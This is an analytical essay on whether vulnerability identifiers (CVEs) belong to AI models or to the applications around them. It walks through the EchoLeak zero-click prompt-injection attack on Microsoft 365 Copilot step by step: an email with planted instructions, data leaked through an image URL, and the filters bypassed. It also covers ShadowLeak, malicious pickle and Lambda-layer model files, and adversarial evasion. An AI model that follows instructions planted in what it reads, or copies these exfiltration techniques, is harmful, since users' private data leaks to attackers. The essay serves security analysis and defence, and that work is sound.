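Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on what counts as using a model securely, which is also the test in rule 4.2.14. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a route for sending data out. An application that lacks any one of these cannot leak private data in this way. If leaving one out counts as secure use, then models can be used securely and the flaw belongs to the applications that combine all three. But some products need both private data and outsiders' text to be useful, so their developers can only try to block every route for sending data out.

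### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office applications, is a product of this kind. It answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and adding them to the model's prompt. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft assigned it CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines why Copilot's defences failed.

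The attacker's email contains instructions that read as if meant for the employee. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot about a subject the email appears to cover. Copilot then retrieves the email together with internal material. The model follows the email's instructions and picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt, then writes it into the web address of an image. When Copilot displays the answer, the employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

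| Defence | Why it failed | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier meant to catch prompt injection | The email never mentioned AI or Copilot | A separate classifier in the application |
| Separation of the email's instructions from the employee's | Nothing enforced one | The model and the way Copilot built the prompt |
| Filter that removed external links from answers | It missed an alternative way of writing links and images | Application code |
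| List of sites from which the browser could load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses | Application settings and another Microsoft service |

This case supports Premise 3 fairly well. The link filter and the list of permitted sites had flaws that any web developer would recognise, whichever model Copilot used. Ravia describes the attack as a chain of traditional and AI vulnerabilities, with prompt injection at its core.

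However, one of the failed controls in the "surrounding software" was itself a trained model, a classifier whose weakness Ravia attributes partly to a shortage of realistic training examples. Nothing would have leaked if the main model had ignored the email. The filter would also have prevented a leak by this route if it had caught the link, so causation alone does not show that the flaw was in the application.

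A better reason to assign the CVE to the application is that the flaw could be reliably fixed there. Microsoft could change the link filter and then check that this way of writing a link no longer worked, but retraining the model would not have given it that assurance. Reddy and Gujral describe changes to the application. Copilot now strips such links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

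A lasting fix might involve models as well as applications. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, sees the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process" as the basic design flaw. He said that the redesign could happen in models, which researchers are trying to make better at distinguishing instructions from data, or in applications, through mandatory guardrails. If models eventually made this distinction reliably, a particular model's failure to do so might start to look like a flaw in that model.

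EchoLeak does not justify a CVE for the model under NVIDIA's two questions. It is arguable whether the model failed its intended function, because that function included following instructions in text. On the second question, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, so the susceptibility was hardly unique to one model.

### What the EchoLeak record tells other users

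Microsoft deployed the final fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published the CVE Record on 11 June. The copy at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the affected product as "Microsoft 365 Copilot", with a dash for the version, and does not name a model in any field. The record carries the tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Microsoft described the flaw as an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It classified the flaw under CWE-74, a broad category for injection flaws, rather than the narrower CWE entry about input to language models.

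Microsoft and the NVD analysts agreed that the application was the affected product, but Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 and the NVD analysts scored it at 7.5. According to the scoring details at GCVE, Microsoft judged that the harm crossed a security boundary beyond the component with the flaw and included a small loss of data integrity, while the NVD analysts accepted neither point.

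Copilot customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* describes the publication as purely for transparency. A customer who still wanted to review old emails could not learn from the record when the exposure began, because Microsoft entered a dash where it could have given dates. The record's title also does little to distinguish the flaw, since Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a May 2026 advisory for a different flaw, CVE-2026-26129, has the same title as the EchoLeak record.

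Suppose a law firm has built an assistant that reads clients' emails. The assistant runs on GPT-4, which Ravia names as the model behind Copilot. A scanner that looks up the firm's components will not return CVE-2025-32711, because the firm does not run Copilot. But Ravia warns that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input might be vulnerable to similar attacks. Automated matching would miss this warning, although a person who opened the CVE record could find it through a link to Aim's research.

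The law firm also cannot count on every similar product having a CVE record. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email contained visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's monitoring could miss it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The policy OpenAI published that November generally excludes server-side issues, so a flaw like EchoLeak, which gets a CVE identifier at Microsoft, would ordinarily get none at OpenAI.

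Premise 5 is most persuasive here, because a record naming GPT-4 would not necessarily have served the law firm better. The firm would have learned that GPT-4 can follow instructions in an email, which is true of language models in general, but not whether its own assistant had a way to send data out, which largely determines whether the weakness leads to a leak. If every language model had such a record, scanners would flag every application that used one, and security teams would probably learn to ignore the warning.

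### Fixable flaws

One objection to premise 4 is that a model's developer can retrain it and release a new version. NVIDIA's best reply is that retraining may only make the problem rarer, so users cannot be sure the new version is free of it.

But the same standard is a problem for application CVEs. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system, from a mitigation (filtering is one of their examples), which reduces the impact but leaves the vulnerability in place. Replacing a model could therefore count as a fix, while much of what NVIDIA asks of applications would be mitigation. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak closed the known routes for data to leave, but Copilot presumably still runs on a model that an email can influence.

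The repair process also took about five months, which Gruss told Goldman was "on the (very) high side". Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Gruss attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the flaw and the time needed to find and educate the right teams.

NVIDIA could fairly answer that Microsoft did finish its fix, because the CVE ID covers only the chain of failures that Microsoft closed, not the general tendency of models to follow planted instructions. In this respect, an application flaw is more discrete than most flaws in weights. But a flaw doesn't have to be fixable to get a CVE ID. The CVE rules recommend assignment whether or not a fix exists, so Premise 4 is best understood as a proposal about what CVE IDs should be for.

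Other companies want the program to serve a wider purpose. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) supports NVIDIA's account that backdoored models and poisoned datasets have traditionally fallen outside CVE's scope, but rejects the conclusion that they should stay outside it. The company, which sells security products, says this exclusion creates blind spots and wants to integrate new standards for AI vulnerabilities into frameworks such as CVE. Its post does not explain what a user would do on receiving a record for a model, although premises 4 and 5 both require an explanation.

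### Properties that all models share

As the Bluetooth example showed, one CVE ID can cover a flaw that many products share. Spring and colleagues also cite CVE-2014-3566, which covers a flaw in SSL 3.0, an old protocol for encrypting web traffic. But that ID was useful because administrators could turn off SSL 3.0 and use its successor, Transport Layer Security. A company that wants a language model immune to prompt injection has nothing to switch to, so this precedent only slightly weakens premise 5.

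Differences between models are a more serious problem for the premise. In a hypothetical test, testers put two models in turn behind the same email assistant and send each 100 malicious emails. One model follows the planted instructions in 60 cases and the other in 2. A gap that large would come from the weights, since nothing else changed, and the company could act on it by choosing the second model. NVIDIA's second question barely accommodates this case, because it contrasts an issue unique to one model with an attack that works on all of them.

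Ravia gives some reason to think the choice of model matters. He says the capabilities that made GPT-4 useful for business tasks also made it very good at following an attacker's complex instructions, which was critical to the attack. A less capable model might have failed to carry them out. But he reports no comparison with another model in Copilot, so this is an informed judgement.

NVIDIA could reply that a success rate is not a vulnerability. If 2 in 100 attacks succeed, an attacker who sends fifty emails can expect one to work, so even the better model is not safe. The rate would also change with the application's instructions and filters, so it is hard to attribute to the model alone. And a CVE Record marks a version as affected or unaffected, so somebody would have to decide what success rate makes a model affected.

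CNAs have made such decisions before. MD5's resistance to attack always depended on how much computing power an attacker had, and version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules allowed CNAs to recognise a new vulnerability when growing computing power makes an old algorithm insecure. For models, a CNA would need an agreed test and a threshold. If one model then did far worse than its competitors across many different applications, a record naming it would give users information they could act on, and premise 5 would not apply to it.

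## Code that runs when a model file is loaded

NVIDIA's argument is strongest when a model file contains code that runs when the file is loaded, because the weights play no part in the attack. NVIDIA concludes that any CVE for such an attack belongs to the framework, and in practice CNAs usually name the framework or other loading software. Deciding what to do about the malicious file itself is harder, especially when the software that opened it worked as documented.

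### How a pickle file runs instructions

Pickle is Python's standard tool for saving an object and rebuilding it later. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, not a plain copy of its data. The program that reads the file carries out the instructions in order, for example by creating a list and then adding a number to it.

Pickle cannot rebuild every object from numbers and text alone, so it also has instructions that find a named Python function and call it with values from the file. A harmless file might use them to create an empty array of the right size. But an ordinary pickle reader does not limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can write a file that calls a function for running system commands. The function runs during loading, before the model has computed anything, and has all the permissions of the program that loads the file. The file can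 still produce a working model, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

PyTorch, one of the main AI frameworks, relies on pickle to load models, according to HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026). If the weights_only option in its loading function is on, PyTorch replaces its ordinary reader with a restricted one that accepts the kinds of object a set of weights needs and rejects most other function calls. The option is now on by default, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team.

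### Lambda layers and safetensors

Keras, a framework that often runs on top of TensorFlow, builds models out of layers. Most layers are standard, so the model file only has to store their names and settings, and Keras supplies the code. For an operation that Keras lacks, the developer can write a short Python function in a Lambda layer, and Keras saves that function in the model file. JFrog, a software security company, describes the saved function as marshalled Python code, meaning Python has already compiled it and can execute it directly.

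In the formula f(x; θ), a Lambda layer stores part of f in the model file without changing the weights θ. According to the CERT Coordination Center's note *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), an attacker could add a hostile Lambda layer to a popular model, then save and redistribute it. The altered copy could produce the same outputs as the original.

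Safetensors is a file format from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models. Unit 42 describes it as holding only weights and a single block of metadata in JSON, a text format for data. A program loading the file reads the name, shape and position of each array of numbers and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so even an attacker who controls every byte of the file cannot include one. Any functions the model needs have to come from the framework's own code.

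NVIDIA points out that converting a model to a safe format removes the risk. But the conversion itself requires opening the original file, so it should use a restricted reader or run on an isolated machine.

Attackers don't always need a pickle, because weights usually arrive with other files they can exploit. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* list includes CVE-2026-79721 in MLflow, a tool for managing models. MLflow read the name of a Python module from a settings file packaged with the model, then imported that module without checking whether it was safe. The list also includes CVE-2024-0129 in NVIDIA's NeMo, which unpacked model archives carelessly, so a crafted archive could write files anywhere on the disk. Both flaws are in the loading software, which supports NVIDIA's conclusion.

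### Three loader records

The table compares three flaws in software that loads model files. The details come from OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), GCVE's *CVE-2026-3071* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025). OSV is a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, and GHSA numbers identify GitHub advisories.

| CVE ID | Product named | Affected versions | What went wrong | Remedy |
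|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | 2.5.1 and earlier | A hostile file could run code even with weights_only on | Upgrade to 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-3071 | Flair | 0.4.1 onward | Flair's loader turned weights_only off | No fixed version listed; the safer setting is weights_only on |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | The safe_mode option had no effect on an older file format | Upgrade to 3.11.3 |

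None of these records names a model as the affected product.

The PyTorch flaw was serious because it broke the protection that careful users relied on. PyTorch's documentation treated loading with weights_only on as safe, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), and people turned the option on because they knew the alternative was dangerous. Ji'an Zhou found the flaw and showed that a crafted file could still run commands. Turning the option off would not have helped. GitHub assigned the CVE ID, with a severity score of 9.3.

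A CVE ID for PyTorch is much more useful here than one for each hostile file. An attacker can produce a new file in seconds, so a list of hostile files will always be incomplete. Upgrading to PyTorch 2.6.0 blocks every file that relies on this flaw, including undiscovered ones.

Zhou later found another way to bypass the same option. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists versions before 2.10.0 as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* traces the flaw to missing checks in the restricted reader, which applied some instructions to the wrong type of object and did not check that the declared amount of data matched the amount in the file. A crafted file could therefore corrupt the program's memory. A company that upgraded to 2.6.0 to fix the first flaw would have to upgrade again to fix the second, and a scanner that checked the company's PyTorch version could alert it to both.

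### Whose loader

The loader in Flair, a text-processing library, calls PyTorch's loading function with weights_only off, so the ordinary pickle reader opens whatever file the user supplies. HiddenLayer emailed Flair's developers in December 2025 and February 2026, then published its report on 26 February. The report's timeline lists no reply. HiddenLayer is a CNA and assigned the CVE ID itself.

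Rule 4.2.14 depends on whether there is a secure way to use another product's functionality. The flaw belongs to Flair because PyTorch offered a secure way and Flair didn't use it. Other products have had similar flaws and received their own CVE IDs. Stanza, a language library from Stanford, tried to load files with weights_only on but turned it off if loading failed, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-54499*. An attacker could deliberately make the first attempt fail. Stanza's developers fixed this in version 1.12.2.

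When the restricted reader itself failed, by contrast, the flaw was in PyTorch, and one CVE ID covered it. The rules therefore divide responsibility fairly clearly among the layers of loading software, regardless of which model was in the file.

Records for loaders can still give the wrong affected versions. The version range for CVE-2026-3071 has no upper limit, so a scanner would keep flagging Flair after a repair until somebody updated the record. An earlier record, CVE-2024-10073, covered another unsafe loader in Flair and listed version 0.15.0 as fixed because Flair had dropped the feature that used it. But the official packages for 0.15.0 and 0.15.1 still contained the loader, and a program could still call it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-76843* (2026). A scanner relying on the earlier record would have passed both versions until VulnCheck, another CNA, assigned a new CVE ID in August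 2026.

Keras's safe_mode, which is on by default, blocks the Python code that a Lambda layer can carry, but its developers have had to repair it several times. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes a file that contained no Python code but got past safe_mode by making Keras misuse one of its own functions. Version 3.11.0 fixed that flaw, but versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 had another, CVE-2025-49655, which also let a hostile file run code with safe_mode on, according to Debian's *CVE-2025-49655*. Users who had upgraded to 3.11.0 for the first fix therefore needed 3.11.3 for the second, which they could hardly have known without records listing the affected versions.

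### When running code is the documented behaviour

A framework's developers can respond to a report by pointing out that their documentation already warns users. When CERT/CC told Google about Lambda layers in 2024, Google held that the issue was not a vulnerability because TensorFlow's security documentation already covered it. That documentation describes models as practically programs and warns that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code".

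CERT/CC assigned CVE-2024-3660 to Keras anyway, partly because a CVE would give users a reason to upgrade to version 2.13, where safe_mode is on by default. It also argued that many people who download models do not realise that models can contain programs. They may expect a trusted library to run only its own code, and a model only to compute a prediction. CERT/CC called these expectations an implicit security policy.

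The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers both explicit and implicit policies, so each side could base its position on it. Google relied on what the documentation said, and CERT/CC relied on what users were likely to assume. CERT/CC seems to have the better case for Keras 2, because a user who has never heard of Lambda layers has little reason to look for a warning about them. But its note includes no survey of users, and if assumptions can establish an implicit policy, many documented features could count as vulnerabilities.

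The same disagreement arose over CVE-2025-9905. Keras's documentation stated that safe_mode applied only to the newer .keras format, and the reporter of the flaw accepted that the behaviour was in some sense intentional. The reporter objected that when safe_mode was on, Keras opened older .h5 files without warning that the option had no effect. The reporter had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the option, even after reading the documentation. The sample was small and informal, but security researchers should be harder to mislead than most users.

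This time Google assigned the CVE ID itself, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025). Google may have changed its view of documented behaviour, or it may have distinguished a dangerous feature from a safety option that silently fails. On the second view, a warning in the documentation is a good response when users ask for something risky, but a poor one when they ask for protection.

Developers and researchers have not settled on one way to handle these flaws. *ZDI-25-1149* (2025), from Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and discloses vulnerabilities, concerns a product that could run an attacker's code when it opened a model file. The vendor rejected the report in December 2024, and Zero Day Initiative published it a year later. HiddenLayer lists some loader flaws under its own SAI-ADV numbers instead of CVE IDs. One is in TensorFlow Probability, a statistics library that used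 pickle to rebuild part of a model. Two others are in Watchtower, a Bosch tool that scans models for vulnerabilities, which ran hostile code in a Keras file when a user scanned the file.

Sometimes an attack through a model file succeeds even though none of the software that loaded the file would get a CVE ID. Suppose the company with the NeMo server also has an old PyTorch model that won't open with weights_only on. An engineer writes a short script that turns the option off, and the file runs malicious code when it loads. PyTorch wouldn't get a CVE ID because it behaved as documented. The script has a flaw, but it is ineligible because the company never released it.

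### A vulnerable loader, an unsafe format and a malicious file

NVIDIA blames attacks during model loading on "insecure serialization formats and framework flaws", where serialization means saving an object to a file. Insecure formats and framework flaws need different fixes, and neither category covers the attacker's file itself.

A vulnerable loader, such as PyTorch 2.5.1, is a product with a flaw that its developers can repair. It is vulnerable even if every file it has opened was harmless. Flair users had good reason to act on CVE-2026-3071 even though CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in the record a published demonstration of the attack but no attacks in practice.

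An unsafe format, such as pickle, is one whose design allows a file to carry instructions. Rule 4.2.14 points toward assigning CVE IDs to products that read pickles insecurely, rather than one ID to pickle itself, because there are safer ways to read a pickle, such as a restricted reader. The old encryption protocol SSL 3.0, by contrast, was assigned one ID for the protocol itself. CWE-502 already covers the general mistake of deserializing untrusted data. CERT/CC advises framework developers not to use pickle in sensitive applications and, if they need to store code in files, to limit what the code can do.

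A malicious model file is one made or altered to attack whoever loads it. Many ordinary models use pickle, so using it does not make a file malicious. Upgrading software does not repair a malicious file. A safe loader protects the machine it runs on, but the file will still work against anyone who opens it with a permissive loader. A user who finds such a file should delete it and, if a loader has already run its code, investigate the machine.

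### What malicious packages get

Attackers have long put hostile code in packages that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). CNAs may assign CVE IDs to products that somebody has modified to be malicious. The examples in version 4.0 of the rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*, are trojan horses, backdoors and "similar supply chain compromises".

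CNAs have used this permission for some well-known products. CVE-2024-3094 covers xz, a widely used compression tool. According to CIRCL, the release archives from version 5.6.0 onward contained hidden instructions that altered the tool's code library during the build. Software that used the library, including a common remote login program, could then run the altered code. The xz case is not a rare exception, since CIRCL lists 555 vulnerabilities under CWE-506, the category for embedded malicious code.

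One entry in that category is CVE-2026-111862, which covers Rank Math SEO PRO, a WordPress plugin. The malware was only in copies of version 3.0.123 that users downloaded or updated to during about eleven hours in October 2026. The version number cannot distinguish the infected copies from the clean ones, so the record gives the times.

The same approach would work for a model. Suppose an intruder gets into a developer's account and replaces a model file for one night with a copy that contains a malicious Lambda layer. This closely resembles what happened to Rank Math, so a CNA could reasonably assign a CVE ID that names the model as the affected product and gives the hours of exposure, even though the weights were unchanged. CNAs already assign CVE IDs to similar compromises of ordinary software, although NVIDIA would leave such cases to supply chain tools.

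If the attacker instead uploads the altered copy from a new account under a similar name, it is probably just malware and would not get a CVE ID.

Malicious packages can get other identifiers whether or not they get CVE IDs. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a public collection of malicious package reports and gives each one an identifier beginning with MAL. OSV imports these reports and publishes them alongside ordinary vulnerabilities. For example, attackers used phishing to take over num2words, a PyPI package that turns numbers into words, and uploaded two versions containing malicious code. That incident is listed as MAL-2025-6794, and CIRCL's copy of the GitHub advisory shows that it also has identifiers from GitHub and PyPI's own advisory database. Users were advised to remove the affected versions.

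These databases can list a package that was malicious from the start, not only a genuine product that somebody later modified. CIRCL also republishes a 2020 GitHub advisory for "eact", a malicious npm package whose name is one letter short of the popular package React. A scanner can match a MAL number to an installed package just as it matches a CVE ID.

A malicious model file, like a malicious package, can sit in a public registry under a plausible name and run code with the user's permissions. Programmers expect a package to contain code, but many people expect a model file to contain only data. A safe loader can also keep hostile code in a model file from running, whereas using a package normally requires running its code. A separate CVE identifier is therefore more important for a malicious package, though one for a hostile model file would still help people find out whether the file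 had reached their machines.

The table shows what gets a CVE identifier when a loader opens a file. "Unsafe" means the loader will run code from the file.

| Loader | File | Result | Identifier for the loader | Identifier for the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Benign | The model loads | None | None |
| Safe | Malicious | The hostile code does not run | None | Possibly a CVE ID if somebody altered a genuine release; otherwise no CVE ID. A MAL number if the file came in a reported package |
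| Unsafe | Benign | The model loads, but the user is exposed to other files | A CVE ID for a flaw in a public product; often none if the behaviour is documented | None |
| Unsafe | Malicious | The hostile code runs | As for an unsafe loader with a benign file | As for a safe loader with a malicious file |

The engineer's script falls in the last row and is the worst case for the company. The loader gets no CVE ID, because PyTorch worked as documented and the script was private. The model file doesn't get one either if it was malicious from the start. It probably has no MAL number, since a model downloaded from Hugging Face is not a PyPI or npm package. A scanner vendor's own database might list it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) uses one such database to study 16,977 flagged models, and notes that a flagged file poses little practical risk if nobody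 loads it.

NVIDIA's position allows for this gap, because it proposes supply chain tools for compromised files and a MAL number is one such tool. A CVE ID would also suit the file poorly, since there may be no supplier to notify and no fixed version to install. But the company that has the file still needs a way to check whether it is on its other servers, and the CVE Record for a loader does not provide one.

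## Attacks on a model's normal behaviour

A safe loader stops hostile code in a model file from running, but some attacks on models don't need any. The attacker only sends inputs, and the framework correctly computes each output from the input and the model's weights.

In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, for example by adding a sentence that gets a fraudulent message past the email model. A jailbreak gets a chat model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. In training-data leakage, a model's outputs reveal data it was trained on, such as a stranger's phone number.

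Most models are probably open to all of these attacks to some degree, which suggests that the weaknesses are common to models as a class. But a particular attack can still depend on a particular model. For example, many models memorise some of their training data, but a model can only repeat a patient's record if that record was in its training data. The tendency to memorise would suit a CWE entry, while the leak of that record affects only that model and perhaps its derivatives.

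A case of model extraction has already received a CVE ID. Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter, put its classifier's scores in email headers. An attacker could collect the scores, build a copycat model and learn from it how to write malicious emails that score well, according to *CVE-2019-20634* by MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE list. The product field in MITRE's record contains only "n/a", but *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a matchable product name for Email Protection. Naming the product makes sense, since Proofpoint could presumably have hidden the scores without changing the weights.

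### One CVE ID for gradient descent

CERT/CC's note on classifiers, VU#425163, describes a flaw that no single supplier could fix. Training looks for weights that minimise the average error over examples:

$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(x;\theta),\, y\big)$$

Here y is the correct label for input x, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Finding the exact minimum is usually infeasible for a neural network, so developers use gradient descent to find weights θ̂ that are good enough. CERT/CC defines the vulnerability as follows. Given an input x that the trained network labels y, an attacker can find another input x′ such that

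$$\lVert x - x' \rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x';\hat\theta) = y' \neq y$$

where ε is a small limit on the change and y′ is a label the attacker wants. An attacker who has the weights can do this with the same mathematics that trained the model, by holding θ̂ fixed and adjusting x step by step. CERT/CC puts the effort at anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

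CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary", which is too strong if it means any size, however small. A neural network normally gives the same label to inputs that are close enough together, unless they lie on the boundary between two labels. The smallest change that alters the label can therefore differ from model to model, even if every model has one.

Spring and colleagues, three of whom helped write the note, checked whether this flaw would get an ID under the 2020 CVE rules. They first asked whether it was a vulnerability. Gradient descent has no owner who could declare the flaw a vulnerability, whereas a standards body maintains MD5. But a product's acceptable rate of false alarms or missed detections could serve as its security policy, and an attacker who supplies inputs that would otherwise be rare can push the error rate above that limit. The attack would also do harm in at least some systems.

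Spring and colleagues then asked how many IDs the flaw should get, and compared it with errors in floating-point arithmetic, the approximate way computers represent fractions. Programmers know how to handle these errors safely, so a program that fails to do so gets its own ID. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so under the rules a single ID would cover every affected product. The flaw was also public and within CERT/CC's scope. They concluded that, by the letter of the rules, VU#425163 seemed to qualify for a CVE ID.

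That result depends on what counts as using gradient descent securely. For example, a factory might train a model to predict when its machines will wear out, using only readings from its own sensors. An attacker who cannot influence those readings cannot carry out the attack. If this counts as secure use, then under the rules each application that exposes its model to attackers would get its own ID, and gradient descent would get none.

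Several of the authors and analysts at CERT/CC thought the flaw would suit a CWE entry better. They gave three reasons:

- Nobody owns the algorithm, so nobody is responsible for repairing it.
- Models differ in how much attacker-controlled input they receive, so a system can contain such a model without being exploitable.
- Many organisations require their staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, and the only known remedy was to add layers of protection around the model.

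The lack of an owner is the weakest reason, because abandoned software can also get CVE IDs. The difference in exposure is a better reason. Ordinary software libraries have a similar problem, since a program may never call the vulnerable function, but a security team can often check whether it does. The team would have more trouble finding out which of its products contain a model trained by gradient descent, because suppliers seldom disclose their training methods.

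Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change. When they wrote, CWE-1039 already covered much of this flaw.

### A severity score of 10.0

Spring and colleagues also tried to score VU#425163 under CVSS 3.1, in which analysts score the "reasonable worst case". The table gives their choices and the CVSS formula's value for each.

| Metric | Choice | Reason | Value |
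|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Some systems accept inputs remotely | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker can automate the attack | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | Some systems accept inputs from anyone | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | The user need not do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model can affect the car or robot around it | Selects the formula |
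| Confidentiality | None | Set aside for the calculation | 0 |
| Integrity | High | The attacker chooses the answer | 0.56 |
| Availability | High | A car could crash | 0.56 |

The formula first combines the three kinds of harm:

$$\text{ISS} = 1 - (1-0)(1-0.56)(1-0.56) = 0.8064$$

With changed scope, the impact and exploitability scores are:

$$\text{Impact} = 7.52\,(\text{ISS}-0.029) - 3.25\,(\text{ISS}-0.02)^{15} \approx 5.76$$

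$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

The base score is 1.08 times their sum, or about 10.42, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

The car crash scenario is based on an attack that researchers demonstrated on a closed course, where stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes. The same CVE ID would also cover a model that sorts holiday photographs. But an algorithm's worst case is the worst case across all products that use it, so the score reflects the most dangerous use anyone can reasonably imagine.

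Scoring each downloadable model separately would not help much. A developer who publishes an object detector does not know whether users will put it in a car or a photo album, so Spring and colleagues expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0. CVSS also has no metric for how often an attack succeeds or how large a change it needs. The closest metric, attack complexity, has only two settings, and changing it to High would still leave VU#425163 at 8.7. A model that resists most attacks could therefore get almost the same score as one that resists hardly any.

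The Proofpoint flaw scored only 3.7, because the scorer knew which product had the flaw and judged that the flaw exposed a little confidential information. This suggests the extreme scores come mainly from not knowing how people will use the model. Spring and colleagues blamed CVSS, which has had similar problems with medical devices and robots. They preferred a scheme that considers who is setting the priorities. CERT/CC left the severity fields in its own note blank.

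A flaw can still get a CVE ID if its CVSS score is uninformative, but the ID would be less useful. Many security teams use CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, and several hundred records all rated "critical" would not help them choose.

### CVE-tee

In a second thought experiment, Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if CNAs assigned IDs to trained models instead of algorithms. As their example, they used an attack by Xu and colleagues, who had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Both detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Spring and colleagues named the imaginary record CVE-tee.

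The maintainers of torchvision and darknet, two software projects that distribute pre-trained copies of these detectors, would be the obvious people to notify. But the companies most at risk are those that have built cameras or alarms on the detectors, and no list of them exists. Notice would also come late, because researchers who attack models tend to publish without warning suppliers. In ordinary software security, the person who finds a flaw usually gives the supplier time to prepare a fix.

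Listing the affected copies would be even harder. Xu and colleagues did not specify exactly which model files they had used, so Spring and colleagues inferred from the paper that the torchvision and darknet copies were vulnerable. Faster R-CNN first appeared in 2015 as MATLAB code. Its creators later released a Python version, and other programmers rebuilt it in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras. Two copies with the same architecture and training data can have different weights if developers trained them separately, and the shirt might fool only one of them. The same is true of fine-tuned derivatives. Somebody would have to test each copy, because the name "Faster R-CNN" would not show whether a file was affected.

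It is unclear whether CVE-tee should be one ID. The two detectors have different architectures and weights, and retraining one would not fix the other, so a CNA could reasonably treat their flaws as separate even though the same attack exploits both.

An operator could do more with CVE-tee than with a CVE ID for gradient descent. The advice for VU#425163 would be general, such as adding monitoring or filtering the model's inputs. For CVE-tee, a warehouse could require staff to wear a uniform and have a guard enforce the rule. Or it could switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images, because making a shirt with a misleading heat pattern is much harder than printing one with a misleading visible pattern.

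This advice partly answers NVIDIA's objection that a CVE for a model gives users nothing they can act on. But a uniform rule does not stop an intruder who climbs the fence at night, and infrared cameras could cost far more than a software update. An operator would also need to know which detector its cameras contain, which the supplier may never have disclosed.

Spring and colleagues worried that researchers might see a CVE ID as a black mark and stop publishing their models. A researcher who does not know how to repair a model gets little from the ID except embarrassment. They also thought that assigning IDs might start useful conversations between researchers who attack models and the teams that protect them, but they had no evidence about which effect would be larger.

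### How many model CVEs there would be

Spring and colleagues estimated that flaws in trained models would add no more than several hundred CVE IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for all products in 2019. They also wrote that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, and that every released machine learning system would therefore have open CVE IDs.

These claims are hard to reconcile if each vulnerable model gets an ID. Hugging Face now hosts more than two million models. Assigning an ID to each would take a century at the 2019 rate, and 300 IDs a year would cover about one model in 6,700.

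The estimate makes more sense as a forecast of how many flaws people would report, because CVE has only ever tried to number flaws that someone finds and submits. Spring and colleagues cite a list of more than 1,900 papers on adversarial attacks published between 2014 and 2020, or roughly 300 a year. If each paper led to about one ID, there would be hundreds of IDs a year. Many of those papers probably attacked no public model, which would lower the number.

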